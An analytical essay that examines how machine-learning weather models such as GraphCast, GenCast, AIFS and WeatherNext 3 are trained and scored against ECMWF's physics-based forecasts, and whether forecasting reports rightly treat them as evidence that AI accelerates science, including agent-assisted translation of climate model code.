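# Machine-learning weather forecasting as evidence that AI speeds up science

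## How machine-learning weather models work and how they score against ECMWF

Machine-learning weather models are neural networks trained on records of past weather to predict future weather. Until about 2022, the leading global forecasts all came from physics-based models, which step the equations of the atmosphere forward in time on a supercomputer. Google DeepMind, Huawei, NVIDIA and others have since built networks that match or beat the best physics-based models on most standard measures of accuracy and run in minutes on a single chip. These networks are usually compared with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which is run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, and has long been the leading physics-based model. ECMWF now also runs its own machine-learning model alongside the IFS.

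Writers on the future of AI cite these results as evidence that AI can advance science, as the research group Epoch AI does in *AI in 2030* (2025). The strength of this evidence depends partly on what the scores measure and partly on what the networks do, which is only part of the work of forecasting.

### From observations to a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from observations by satellites, ground stations, balloons, aircraft and ships. These leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured at any moment, so ECMWF combines them with a recent short forecast to estimate the state of the air at every point of a global grid. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its product the analysis. ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, then uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to compute the state a few minutes later, and repeats this step out to 10 or 15 days. At full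 resolution, its grid points lie about 9 km apart. HRES, ECMWF's single forecast at that resolution, needed around an hour of supercomputer time to reach day ten.

Small errors in the starting estimate grow fast, so one run is not enough. *AI weather models beat traditional forecasts* (Kitsios, 2024) explains that weather services therefore run the model many times, each time from a slightly different estimate of the current weather. This set of runs is called an ensemble. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, has 50 of these runs, and ECMWF also adds random disturbances to the model itself during each one. If 15 of the 50 runs predict a gale in Hamburg on Thursday, the forecast chance of a gale is about 30%.

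A machine-learning weather model replaces only the part of a conventional forecast that steps the weather forward in time. Nearly all of these models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather with no gaps in space or time, which a weather centre makes by running decades of old observations through one fixed version of its data assimilation system. ERA5 has hundreds of variables for every hour, on a grid of 0.25 degrees (about 28 km at the equator). It is partly a product of physics, because a 2016 version of the IFS estimated whatever the instruments didn't measure.

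Google DeepMind's GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how these models are trained. The network takes in the current state of the global atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state consists of 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points. During training, a program compared each prediction with the ERA5 data for that hour and adjusted the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference. Training on data from 1979 to 2017 took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. The model makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, feeding its output back in as input. Because errors compound from step to step, the later stages of training scored sequences of predictions up to three days long.

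The network contains no equations of motion, and nothing in it rules out physically impossible forecasts. An early version of AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learning model, often forecast negative rainfall. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe the fix, a final layer that sets negative values to zero. When they retrained the new model without applying this layer to total rainfall, its rain forecasts were about as good as the old version's, so most of the improvement in rain forecasts had come from adding by hand the constraint that rainfall cannot be negative.

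GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and AIFS takes about two and a half minutes. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, report that the ensemble version of AIFS is ten times as fast as the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based system, and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. Those figures leave out training and the analysis from which each forecast starts, which the IFS still has to produce. Lam and colleagues said their approach should not be seen as a replacement for traditional methods, partly because it depends on them for this analysis.

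### Two scores

The standard score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over every grid point and date. Squaring gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees average 2 degrees, but their root-mean-square is about 2.4.

An ensemble needs a score that also judges its spread, and the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For M members x₁ to x_M and an outcome y, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, write it as

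CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The score is the average distance of the members from the outcome, minus half their average distance from one another. Lower scores are better. Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the actual temperature is 21. Their distances from the outcome are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The distances between members average 1.78 over all nine ordered pairs, which include each member paired with itself at a distance of zero. The score is 1.67 minus half of 1.78, or about 0.78 degrees.

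The score would have been 1.00 if all three members had forecast 20, and 1.67 if they had forecast 14, 20 and 26. All three ensembles have the same mean, but the one with a moderate spread has the best score. Over many forecasts, an ensemble gets a low CRPS when its spread matches the actual uncertainty.

### GraphCast, and what "90% of targets" means

The result that first drew wide attention to the field is now four years old and mainly of historical interest. Lam and colleagues ran GraphCast on the weather of 2018, which was not in its training data, and compared its root-mean-square errors with those of HRES, then the most accurate single forecast in operation. They compared the two on 1,380 targets, made up of 69 combinations of variable and height, each forecast at 20 lead times from 12 hours to ten days ahead. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them.

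The 90% figure is the share of targets on which GraphCast beat HRES, and each target is an average over a year of forecasts. It does not mean that GraphCast was right 90% of the time or beat HRES on nine days out of ten. It also counts narrow and wide wins equally, so it does not measure the size of the lead. GraphCast's error was about 7–14% smaller on the headline variable, the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which traces the large highs and lows.

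The 1,380 tests are not independent, because temperatures at neighbouring heights move together and a model that does well at day five will rarely do badly at day five and a half. The percentage of wins also depends on which tests are included. GraphCast's losses cluster high in the stratosphere, so its share of statistically significant wins rises from 89.9% on the full list to 96.9% without the highest level and 99.7% without the highest two. The list excludes rainfall because ERA5's rainfall has known biases.

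### Smoothing, and the turn to ensembles

GraphCast tended to blur its forecasts, a flaw that its squared-error score both hid and encouraged. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing a wind of 20 metres per second to one and leaving the other calm. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time. Otherwise the forecast is off by 20 in both towns, once for predicting a storm that didn't come and once for missing the one that did, which meteorologists call the double penalty. The mean squared error is 200. Predicting 10 metres per second in both towns is always off by 10, for a mean squared error of only 100. Training on squared error therefore teaches a network to predict moderate wind in both towns, even though that outcome cannot happen. The effect grows as forecasts reach further ahead, because the storm's position becomes less certain.

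Blurring explains little of GraphCast's lead over HRES. When Lam and colleagues fitted the best possible blurring filter to each model's forecasts, GraphCast still won on 88.0% of targets. Blurring remains a problem for anyone who needs to know how strong the wind will get. AIFS Single, the version of ECMWF's model that makes one forecast at a time, also trains on squared error. Moldovan and colleagues show that this leads it to forecast too many half-covered skies, when real skies are mostly either clear or overcast. They add that harder training on long chains of forecast steps can raise the headline scores further, but that ECMWF chose a compromise to keep the forecasts realistic.

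An ensemble can solve this by representing the uncertainty through differences between its members, rather than within each one. In the example, an ensemble of two members that place the storm over different towns gets a CRPS of 5 at either town, while one whose members both forecast 10 gets a CRPS of 10.

GenCast, Google DeepMind's successor to GraphCast, generates its ensemble members with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The model starts from pure noise and refines it in stages, guided by the two preceding states of the atmosphere, into a sharp map of the weather 12 hours ahead. Different noise produces a different but equally plausible map. Lang and colleagues use a more direct method for the AIFS ensemble. They inject random noise into the network, run two or four copies side by side during training, and train on a close variant of the CRPS, corrected for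 the small number of copies. The ensemble's members keep their fine detail out to day ten, by which time the version trained on squared error has lost it.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, compared 50-member GenCast forecasts for 2019 with those of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, ENS. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, though Price and colleagues note that the targets are not independent. The largest gains, between 10% and 30%, were mostly in the first three to five days, for surface variables and for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere. They also built a version without diffusion, which made single forecasts from artificially perturbed starting states. That version matched or beat ENS on 82% of targets, but GenCast beat it on 99%, and its forecasts were consistently overconfident.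 Much of GenCast's improvement therefore came from how it represents uncertainty. This comparison is also out of date, since ECMWF has upgraded its ensemble several times since 2019.

### From test years to daily service

GraphCast and GenCast were scored on archived weather, but ECMWF also runs AIFS as a daily forecast. It ran AIFS four times a day as a trial from October 2023 and made AIFS Single fully operational, with round-the-clock support, on 25 February 2025. Moldovan and colleagues tested the August 2025 version on weather from 2023, using the physics-based IFS as the baseline. In the northern hemisphere, AIFS's medium-range forecasts were 12 to 24 hours ahead in skill, so its six-day forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days ahead. For rain, measured against weather stations, the gain was about a day. AIFS did better on moderate rain, between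 1 and 10 mm in 24 hours. Above 10 mm, it forecast too few events and scored somewhat below the IFS, as one would expect from a smoothed forecast on a coarser grid.

The ensemble version of AIFS followed on 1 July 2025, and ECMWF upgraded both AIFS and the IFS on 12 May 2026. The upgrade also ended the duplication between HRES and the control run of ECMWF's ensemble, so HRES, which GraphCast was compared against, is no longer a separate forecast. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, written shortly before that upgrade, AIFS has 5–15% lower errors than the IFS for most variables in the medium range. It predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but tends to underestimate their intensity. It also uses a coarser grid, 31 km compared with 9 km for the IFS.

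The AIFS ensemble does less well against weather-station measurements. Kocsis and Baran compared both ensembles' operational forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground with measurements at 9,246 stations worldwide from July to November 2025. The raw IFS ensemble was substantially better at every lead time from one to fifteen days. Statistical post-processing, which uses past errors to correct new forecasts, closed most of the gap, and the IFS kept a significant lead mainly at short range. The comparison covers only one variable over five months, and it used the first version of the AIFS ensemble, which has since been replaced. AIFS's coarser grid may explain much of the raw gap. Each station gets the forecast of the nearest grid point, which for AIFS can be over a different hill or across a coastline, and post-processing removes the systematic local errors this causes.

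The GraphCast and GenCast teams trained their models on the ERA5 reanalysis and also scored them against it. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared seven machine-learning models with 458 weather stations in India and found errors 15–45% larger than those measured against the reanalysis. The published scores therefore overstate how closely the forecasts match the weather people get. The larger errors do not by themselves show that physics-based models are more accurate, because any gridded forecast will look worse against station readings than against another grid.

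Google's newest model goes at this problem directly. WeatherNext 3, released on 3 September 2026, still starts from ECMWF's analysis, but it also takes in fresh satellite images, which lets it issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six. It trains on station measurements as well as on gridded data. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, tested it on 2024. At stations left out of training, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% better than that of ENS at short lead times. Higher in the atmosphere it improved on its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, by roughly 5%, worth about six hours of lead time, a little over a year after that model appeared. (The traditional rate of progress is about a day per decade.)

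WeatherNext 3 led the current AIFS ensemble by around 10% in the first week of the forecast for variables above the surface. Google ran that comparison, which covers only six weeks, from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) also cites live evaluations by an outside group, Brightband, which rank the model first.

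WeatherNext 3 also has a flaw that comes from its training score. It is trained to minimise the CRPS separately at each place and time, so it can do well at every point while getting the relation between neighbouring points wrong. Rasp and colleagues found distinct hexagonal patterns, caused by the network's internal mesh, in individual members of the ensemble. The patterns were most severe in the rainfall and station forecasts. For rainfall, they still show in the average of all members, though less in the median. Rasp and colleagues still consider the forecasts highly usable, since many users need only the median or the chance of passing some threshold.

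On 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead from AIFS-SUBS, a variant of its machine-learning ensemble model. After about two weeks, most of the information in the starting state is gone, and the remaining skill comes from large, slow patterns such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a mass of tropical cloud and rain that drifts eastward over several weeks. The model moves in steps of 24 hours instead of six, so it feeds its own errors back in fewer times. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), it matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble from week two to week six, with markedly smaller systematic errors, and predicts the oscillation's cloud signal for about eight days longer. Such patterns occur only a few times a year, so a single year would provide too few cases for a reliable test. ECMWF therefore tested the model on five years, 2007 to 2011,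 that it had kept out of the training data.

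## What forecasting reports conclude from the weather results

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, forecasts how AI will develop and affect scientific research, with a chapter on weather. Google DeepMind, which built GraphCast and GenCast, commissioned the report, though Epoch AI states that the views are its authors' own. Anyone can check the weather figures against published papers and ECMWF's tests, so the commission is more of a concern for the choice of examples. Epoch AI chose four fields: software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather. In the last two, the main examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GenCast.

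The report mainly argues that computing power drives progress in AI. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI expects that growth to continue until 2030. The report predicts that models of that size will at least be a valuable tool for researchers, that research done at a desk will flourish, and that work which depends on physical experiments will speed up less.

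### The weather chapter

Epoch AI writes that AI methods can beat the best physics-based ensembles by 10–30% on temperature, pressure, wind and precipitation. The figure comes from the GenCast team. Their preprint, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), gives it only as the range of the model's largest gains and leaves precipitation out of its main results. The typical gain is therefore smaller, and the figure does not cover precipitation.

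For some users, though, it understates the benefit. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that the advantage extends to relative economic value, which measures how much money a forecast saves someone who must decide whether to prepare for bad weather. The measure is 0 for a user who knows only how often such weather occurs and 1 for a user with perfect forecasts. Price and colleagues compared forecasts for someone who would lose a hundred times as much by being caught unprepared for a cyclone as they would spend preparing for it. GenCast was worth 11% more than ENS to that person one day ahead, 38% more at three days and 106% more at five.

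GenCast makes a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip, and Epoch AI expects such low computing requirements to open the field to researchers without supercomputers. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the training data come from physics-based models, and concludes that AI supplements those models more than it replaces them.

Epoch AI expects further progress to come mainly from better forecasts of rare events, better calibration (whether things forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time) and new sources of data. It is unsure how much more accurate point forecasts, meaning predictions for a given place and time, can become at short and medium range, although researchers it cites expect the gains to continue. A weather researcher it interviewed called extreme events difficult but added, "I've learned not to bet against ML." The obstacles it lists are mostly practical, such as funding,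 coordination between institutions, permission to install instruments and delays in receiving data. Readings that a field instrument uploads only every few weeks can help train a model but arrive too late for tomorrow's forecast.

The chapter contains little about research itself. Epoch AI predicts more work on collecting data, fitting new kinds of data into models and checking the results, and suggests that patterns learned by networks could help modellers find physical effects they have missed. The chapter includes no measurement of whether weather research has become faster. Its evidence of benefit is economic, including an estimate that better hurricane forecasts saved the United States $70 billion between 2007 and 2020. That period ended before GraphCast existed, so the estimate shows the value of more accurate forecasts but not what AI has contributed.

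### Where weather differs from the other three fields

In the other three fields, Epoch AI extrapolates scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). It rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, keeps only models that were plausibly the best when they came out, and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores over time. The curve gives a rough date by which AI will solve the benchmark.

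| Field | How the report shows progress | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Curves for fixing real software bugs and for research engineering tasks | General-purpose models and agents |
| Mathematics | Curves for school competitions and for expert-level problems | General-purpose models |
| Molecular biology | Curves for how small molecules attach to proteins and for questions about laboratory protocols | Both specialised tools and general-purpose models |
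| Weather | A timeline of past milestones and expected developments | Specialised tools |

GenCast is the only weather model that Epoch AI names in the chapter's text, and it appears in a footnote about computing costs. Epoch AI doesn't explain why weather gets no curve, but the method would fit badly. An S-curve needs a known ceiling. Perfect weather forecasts are out of reach because small errors in the starting state always grow, but nobody knows exactly where the practical limit lies. Epoch AI puts the traditional limit at about three weeks in one footnote and about two in another, and cites early work suggesting that the traditional limit may be too pessimistic. Without a curve, the chapter contains no numerical prediction of weather forecast accuracy that later results could prove wrong.

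Epoch AI predicts that AI assistants will make researchers at least 10–20% more productive by 2030 on tasks other than experiments. This is the most concrete number in the report's forecast for science, and it comes from randomised trials of software engineers who used Copilot, a coding assistant, from late 2023, not from weather forecasting. Even in software, the evidence was mixed. Six of seven studies found that people worked 20–70% faster or produced that much more, while the seventh, arguably the most rigorous, found that AI slowed them by 20%. Epoch AI's online summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, predicts only that the gain will come "eventually".

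A network that predicts wind is a different kind of AI from an assistant that helps a meteorologist write code. Epoch AI's conclusion separates specialised tools for particular high-value tasks from general-purpose agents that carry out research work. In September 2025 it found the evidence strongest for the tools, though agents have improved a great deal since. The weather results are evidence about the tools, because they show that a network can excel at a well-defined prediction task for which it has plenty of data. They don't show that an agent can do a scientist's job, which is the work the productivity estimate covers.

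### How much computing GenCast took

GenCast's training run was small, though one might expect the best weather models to come from very large runs if computing power drives progress. Price and colleagues first trained it for 2 million steps on a coarse one-degree grid, which took a little over three and a half days. They then trained it for another 64,000 steps on the full quarter-degree grid, which has 16 times as many points, in just under a day and a half. Both stages ran on 32 of Google's TPUv5 chips, for a total of about five days, or 3,840 chip-hours.

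Multiplying that time by the chip's peak speed gives an upper bound on the number of arithmetic operations. The TPUv5 comes in two variants, and Price and colleagues don't specify which they used. The faster one performs up to 459 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v5p*, and the slower one up to 197 trillion, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v5e*. With the faster chip, the bound is

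3,840 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4.59 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ operations.

With the slower chip, the upper bound is about 2.7 × 10²¹. The true number is lower in either case, because chips spend part of their time during training waiting for data. Price and colleagues refer to 32 "instances", which Epoch AI reads as 32 chips. If each instance was instead a machine with four of the faster chips, the bound rises to about 2.5 × 10²².

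Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ operations. That is roughly 16 million times the bound on GenCast's training compute if it used 32 of the faster chips, and about 4 million times the bound if it used four-chip machines. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete one of these 2030 runs. At the same speed, that cluster could have trained GenCast in under two hours, assuming GenCast used 32 chips.

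The weather results do little to support the idea that ever larger training runs drive progress. GenCast succeeded because of forty years of ERA5 data and a training method that could represent uncertainty. Producing the data took a lot of computing, but that computing was used to run a physics-based model.

Epoch AI can fairly reply that its thesis is mainly about general-purpose models. Elsewhere in the report, it writes that narrower models need "data covering the application". Growing compute may also have helped indirectly, since GenCast borrows both diffusion and the transformer, a widely used network design, from general AI research. A small training run also doesn't prove that a larger one would be wasted, and Price and colleagues suggest that a finer grid may be worth trying. But a model trained with 10²⁹ operations would change weather research mainly by doing researchers' work,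 such as writing code and testing ideas, and GenCast's scores don't help predict how well it would do that.

### Stanford's AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, draws a bolder conclusion from weather. Its science chapter opens by claiming that AI is transforming science at an accelerating speed. It attributes the momentum to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded for work on predicting and designing proteins, and to ECMWF's decision to put AI weather models into operation.

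ECMWF's decision to adopt a machine-learning model is in one respect better evidence than any benchmark, because a weather service that already had the leading physics-based model would be unlikely to adopt another that did well only in its developers' tests. But a single deployment cannot show that progress is accelerating, because that requires measuring the speed of progress at two or more times.

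Stanford HAI tracks the number of AI-related publications in the natural sciences, which rose 26%, from 63,547 in 2024 to about 80,150 in 2025. It counts meteorology among the physical sciences, where publications grew about as fast as in the life sciences, so the totals show no particular effect of the weather models. The category may well be too broad to show one. Stanford HAI also cautions that the number of papers mentioning AI does not measure the quality of discoveries.

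The same chapter sorts AI's roles in science into three groups. The first, machine learning on scientific data to build models that predict or explain, is decades old and now commonplace. The second, systems that assist scientists with tasks such as reviewing literature or designing experiments, expanded considerably in 2025. The third, systems that make discoveries with little human guidance, is at an early stage. GenCast and AIFS belong to the first group. Yet Stanford HAI uses Aardvark Weather, a single machine-learning system that replaces the whole conventional forecasting pipeline, to illustrate the year's progress in the other two. Aardvark automates more of the forecast than GenCast does, but it still only produces forecasts and doesn't review literature, design experiments or propose hypotheses.

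Stanford HAI warns that these developments "do not automatically translate into scientific progress", because testing what AI proposes is slow and expensive. The warning appears three pages after the opening claim and is not in the overview.

Some figures also change meaning when summaries repeat them. GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of targets, but a Google page for software developers describes this as a win on over 90% of tested variables. Stanford HAI credits WeatherNext 2 with a "99.9% improvement over predecessor" without specifying what improved. The figure is probably the share of targets on which the model improved, since a 99.9% drop in forecast errors would make its forecasts almost perfect.

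### The argument in four premises

Neither organisation sets out a complete argument from weather to science as a whole. Pieced together from what they write and what a reader has to add, it goes like this:

1. Machine-learning weather models beat the best existing method.
2. Beating that method counts as faster science.
3. The conditions that made this possible hold in other fields, or soon will.
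4. Progress will continue.

Therefore, AI will speed up science broadly.

Epoch AI states the first premise, and Stanford HAI implies it by citing ECMWF's deployment. The premise is true on most standard measures but not all.

The reports offer much less support for the premise that better forecasts count as faster science. Epoch AI assumes it by including weather among its fields of scientific research, while Stanford HAI asserts it in the overview and qualifies it later. Neither defines "faster science" in a way that lets readers check whether weather research has sped up.

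The reports draw almost no conclusions about other fields from the weather results. Epoch AI judges each field on its own evidence, and its ratings differ sharply between fields. It considers a lack of specialist data only a partial bottleneck in weather forecasting but a likely barrier to predicting how molecules behave, where each new data point may need an experiment. Stanford HAI likewise observes that breakthroughs are concentrated in fields that already have good data.

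Epoch AI's broad forecast for science therefore depends very little on the weather results. Without the weather chapter, the 10–20% estimate would be unchanged, and protein prediction would still support the claim about specialised tools. Citing the report's weather results as proof that AI will speed up science in general goes beyond what Epoch AI argued.

### Whether progress will continue

Both organisations assert the fourth premise, which could mean either that weather models keep getting better or that AI keeps succeeding at new scientific tasks. The broad conclusion depends on the second meaning. AI could still transform chemistry if weather forecasts stopped improving, and better forecasts would not by themselves help chemists. Epoch AI's argument about growing compute concerns AI in general, so it is much more relevant to the second meaning than to the first.

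Weather models have developed over the past year largely as Epoch AI expected. It predicted that by 2030 forecasting systems could take in more kinds of data and update more often, and Google's WeatherNext 3 already does both. WeatherNext 3 also gained about six hours of lead time over its predecessor, an improvement that came roughly twice as fast as the traditional rate of 2.4 hours a year. But one improvement by one developer is too little to establish a trend.

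Rare events are harder, because more computing power cannot add real examples of them. Price and colleagues give the example of a high temperature that a place reaches about once in seven years. Forty years of training data contain only about six such episodes for each place. A network can partly make up for this by learning from similar weather elsewhere, and GenCast did beat ENS at predicting heat this extreme. But that success is weak evidence about events with no close precedent anywhere, which would be out-of-distribution, meaning outside the range of cases in the training data.

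The growth of small errors also limits how accurate point forecasts can become, and each gain leaves less room for the next. Beyond two weeks, there may be more room to improve forecasts of slow patterns such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, which ECMWF's new six-week model already predicts better than its physics-based ensemble does.

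## Whether better forecasts mean faster science

Generalizing from weather forecasting to science as a whole depends on counting better forecasts as faster science. "Faster science" can mean that a field's product gets better, that its research gets cheaper or quicker, or that scientists understand their subject better. Meteorology's main product is the forecast, and a weather service can improve it without anyone learning more about why the atmosphere behaves as it does. The weather models provide strong evidence of a better product, some evidence of cheaper research, and so far very little evidence of new understanding.

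### A jump or a faster rate

Physics-based forecasts improved steadily for decades before machine learning arrived. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) put the gain at about one day of useful lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. That is 2.4 hours a year, which makes it easy to convert a gain in lead time into years of ordinary progress:

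years of earlier progress = gain in hours ÷ 2.4

A half-day gain therefore equals five years, and AIFS's lead of 12 to 24 hours over the IFS is worth five to ten.

This is a large gain, but it could be a one-time jump. Suppose AIFS gains 2.4 hours a year from now on, as the IFS used to. Its users would stay five to ten years ahead of where they would otherwise have been, but forecasts would still improve by only one day per decade, the same rate as before.

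A one-time jump is plausible because the networks learn mostly from the ERA5 archive, which gains only one year of weather per year. Progress may slow once they have learned most of what they can from it. But developers can try many designs because training a new network takes days or weeks, and WeatherNext 3 improved on its predecessor at roughly twice the old rate.

Several more releases would have to keep up that pace to show that the rate itself has risen. The old rate gives a gain of 12 hours over five years, so a doubled rate would give 24. The measurement should start after the switch from physics-based models so that it excludes the original jump. Testers would also need to run the old and new networks on the same dates, from the same analysis, and score them on the same variables, preferably against weather stations. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a better analysis or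 a different test for an improvement in the network.

### Cheaper experiments

A forecast that takes minutes on one chip lets researchers run experiments that used to require too much computing. A one-in-a-thousand event has about a 5% chance of appearing in a 50-member ensemble. An ensemble of 5,000 would contain about five examples, enough to start comparing how they develop. Researchers have run very large ensembles started from each day of summer 2023 to study rare and damaging weather.

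Climate research benefits in the same way. In *SamudrACE*, Laure Zanna describes an emulator of the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice that simulates 1,500 years of climate in a day on one GPU. In *AI and climate modeling update*, a RealClimate blog post, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) writes that emulators also help researchers tune physics-based models, fill in scenarios that nobody has simulated and work out what caused a change in the climate. He credits much of this success to researchers being able to check an emulator against the physics-based model it imitates.

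Faster model runs speed up only the part of a project spent running models. If model runs take up a fifth of a two-year project, making them instantaneous saves just under five months, so the work goes 1.25 times as fast. Researchers still have to choose a question, write code, check the results and decide what they mean. This calculation understates the benefit for experiments that researchers previously couldn't run at all.

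### Agents that translate climate models

General-purpose AI agents can do some of that remaining work, particularly the code. Schmidt writes that two years ago he did not know what agentic AI was, and he now calls translating climate models to run on GPUs a more or less perfect use for it. Until very recently, climate models were Fortran programs for conventional processors, while much of the power of new supercomputers is in GPUs. A few groups began translating their models, which took years and cost millions of dollars, but most could not afford to.

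Schmidt's main example is FESOM2, an ocean and sea-ice model from the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage of the work. The team directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to translate about 74,000 lines of Fortran into C and then into a form of C++ that runs on GPUs. They committed code on ten days for the C version and seven for the C++ version, and say the whole job took weeks.

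An earlier attempt by the lead author had failed because small "improvements" to the original Fortran code piled up, each producing plausible output. This time the team told the agent to translate line by line and improve nothing, so any difference from the original had to be a bug. Bugs still got through, including a constant of 10⁻⁹ where the original had 0.1. With that bug, the model ran normally for about 110 simulated days before the central Arctic became unstable, and a wrong comment in the code delayed the diagnosis further.

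Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues then used agents to produce a version in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing (*FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, 2026). They translated one routine at a time and compared its output with that of the C version. Where the order of arithmetic didn't matter, they required agreement to about one part in 10¹⁵. They then ran the JAX model and the original Fortran over the years 1958 to 2019 with the same weather data. Because the ocean is chaotic, even a perfect translation won't reproduce every eddy, so they compared long-term averages. Average sea-surface temperature in both models typically differed from observations by 0.61 °C, but the models differed from each other by only 0.004 °C. The length of the run mattered because an earlier version had leaked fresh water, which showed up only as a slow drift in salinity over decades.

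Unlike the original, the JAX version can calculate in one backward pass how a result, such as the average depth of the ocean's mixed surface layer, would respond to changing a setting at each of about 127,000 points. Without this, researchers would need a separate run for each point. Koldunov and colleagues describe the scientific applications as "potential rather than demonstrated", so they have shown only a faster way to build a research tool.

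Neither study had a comparison group, so the estimated saving depends on how long similar projects have taken elsewhere. The ocean experts also set the strategy, reviewed the code and caught the subtler errors in the physics. But even a saving much smaller than years to weeks would be large, and other researchers report similar experiences. At a meeting described in Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026), Stephan Hoyer of Periodic Labs recalled asking Claude to add a feature to an atmospheric model. He had estimated that the task would take a doctoral student three months, and Claude basically did it in a couple of hours. Ignacio Lopez Gomez of Google Research described a forecasting system for California that was built with agents in one or two months and beats the forecasts now in operation there. Both accounts come from people who build such systems, and neither is a controlled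 measurement.

Translating a program also suits agents unusually well, because they can check every step against the original. Hoyer said that agents are best at tasks whose answers are easy to verify and weaker where the measure of success is fuzzy. He doubted that developers could easily train an agent to direct a research programme lasting several years.

Lopez Gomez compared deep-learning weather models to a very good hammer and agents to a blacksmith who can use all the tools. So far, the agents have saved researchers time more clearly than the weather models have.

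### Is weather predictable beyond two weeks?

Machine-learning weather models might still lead to discoveries about the atmosphere. The best test so far concerns one of meteorology's oldest questions, whether there is a fixed limit to how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.

In ordinary chaos, better measurements always extend the useful forecast. If errors double every two days, each halving of the initial error adds two days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is less predictable than this, because small-scale errors grow faster than large ones and then spread to larger scales. Each halving would then add less time than the last. If the gains were two days, then one, then half a day and so on, they would never total more than four days. Later simulations put the limit for the real atmosphere at roughly two weeks or a little more. Many meteorologists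 reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this hard limit.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to challenge it. They ran a forecast from ERA5's estimate of the weather and measured its error L against what actually happened. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could trace that error back through every six-hour step and calculate how each number in the starting state x had contributed to it. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and repeated the process many times:

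new x = old x − η × ∂L/∂x

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The fitting began with two-day forecasts and gradually moved to longer ones, because the method works poorly when fitting a long forecast all at once.

Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%. In 61 cases the method was extended to 32 days, and the forecasts kept a useful level of skill for 27.5 days. Each of these longer runs took about four hours on one GPU, so one GPU could run all 61 in about ten days.

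The method needs to know the weather of the following weeks, so it cannot produce a real forecast. At most it shows that GraphCast would have followed the weather for nearly a month from some particular starting state. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather analyses. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements and other evidence also suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak, so the network may have detected a real flaw in the data.

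The main objection is that these networks seem to lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors that is supposed to limit how far ahead weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started Huawei's Pangu-Weather model from almost identical states and found that tiny differences grew far too slowly. LMU Munich, Craig's university, concludes that the model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

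In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six models, including GraphCast and GenCast. They shrank the uncertainty in the starting state to a thousandth of its usual size and compared the results with a physics-based model on a 2.5 km grid, fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly. Some of the networks showed no fast early error growth. Others did, but only because of numerical noise, and for some of these the result depended on whether they ran on a GPU or a conventional processor. Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the cause, because the networks' size and design made little difference. The test covered the whole globe but only one starting date.

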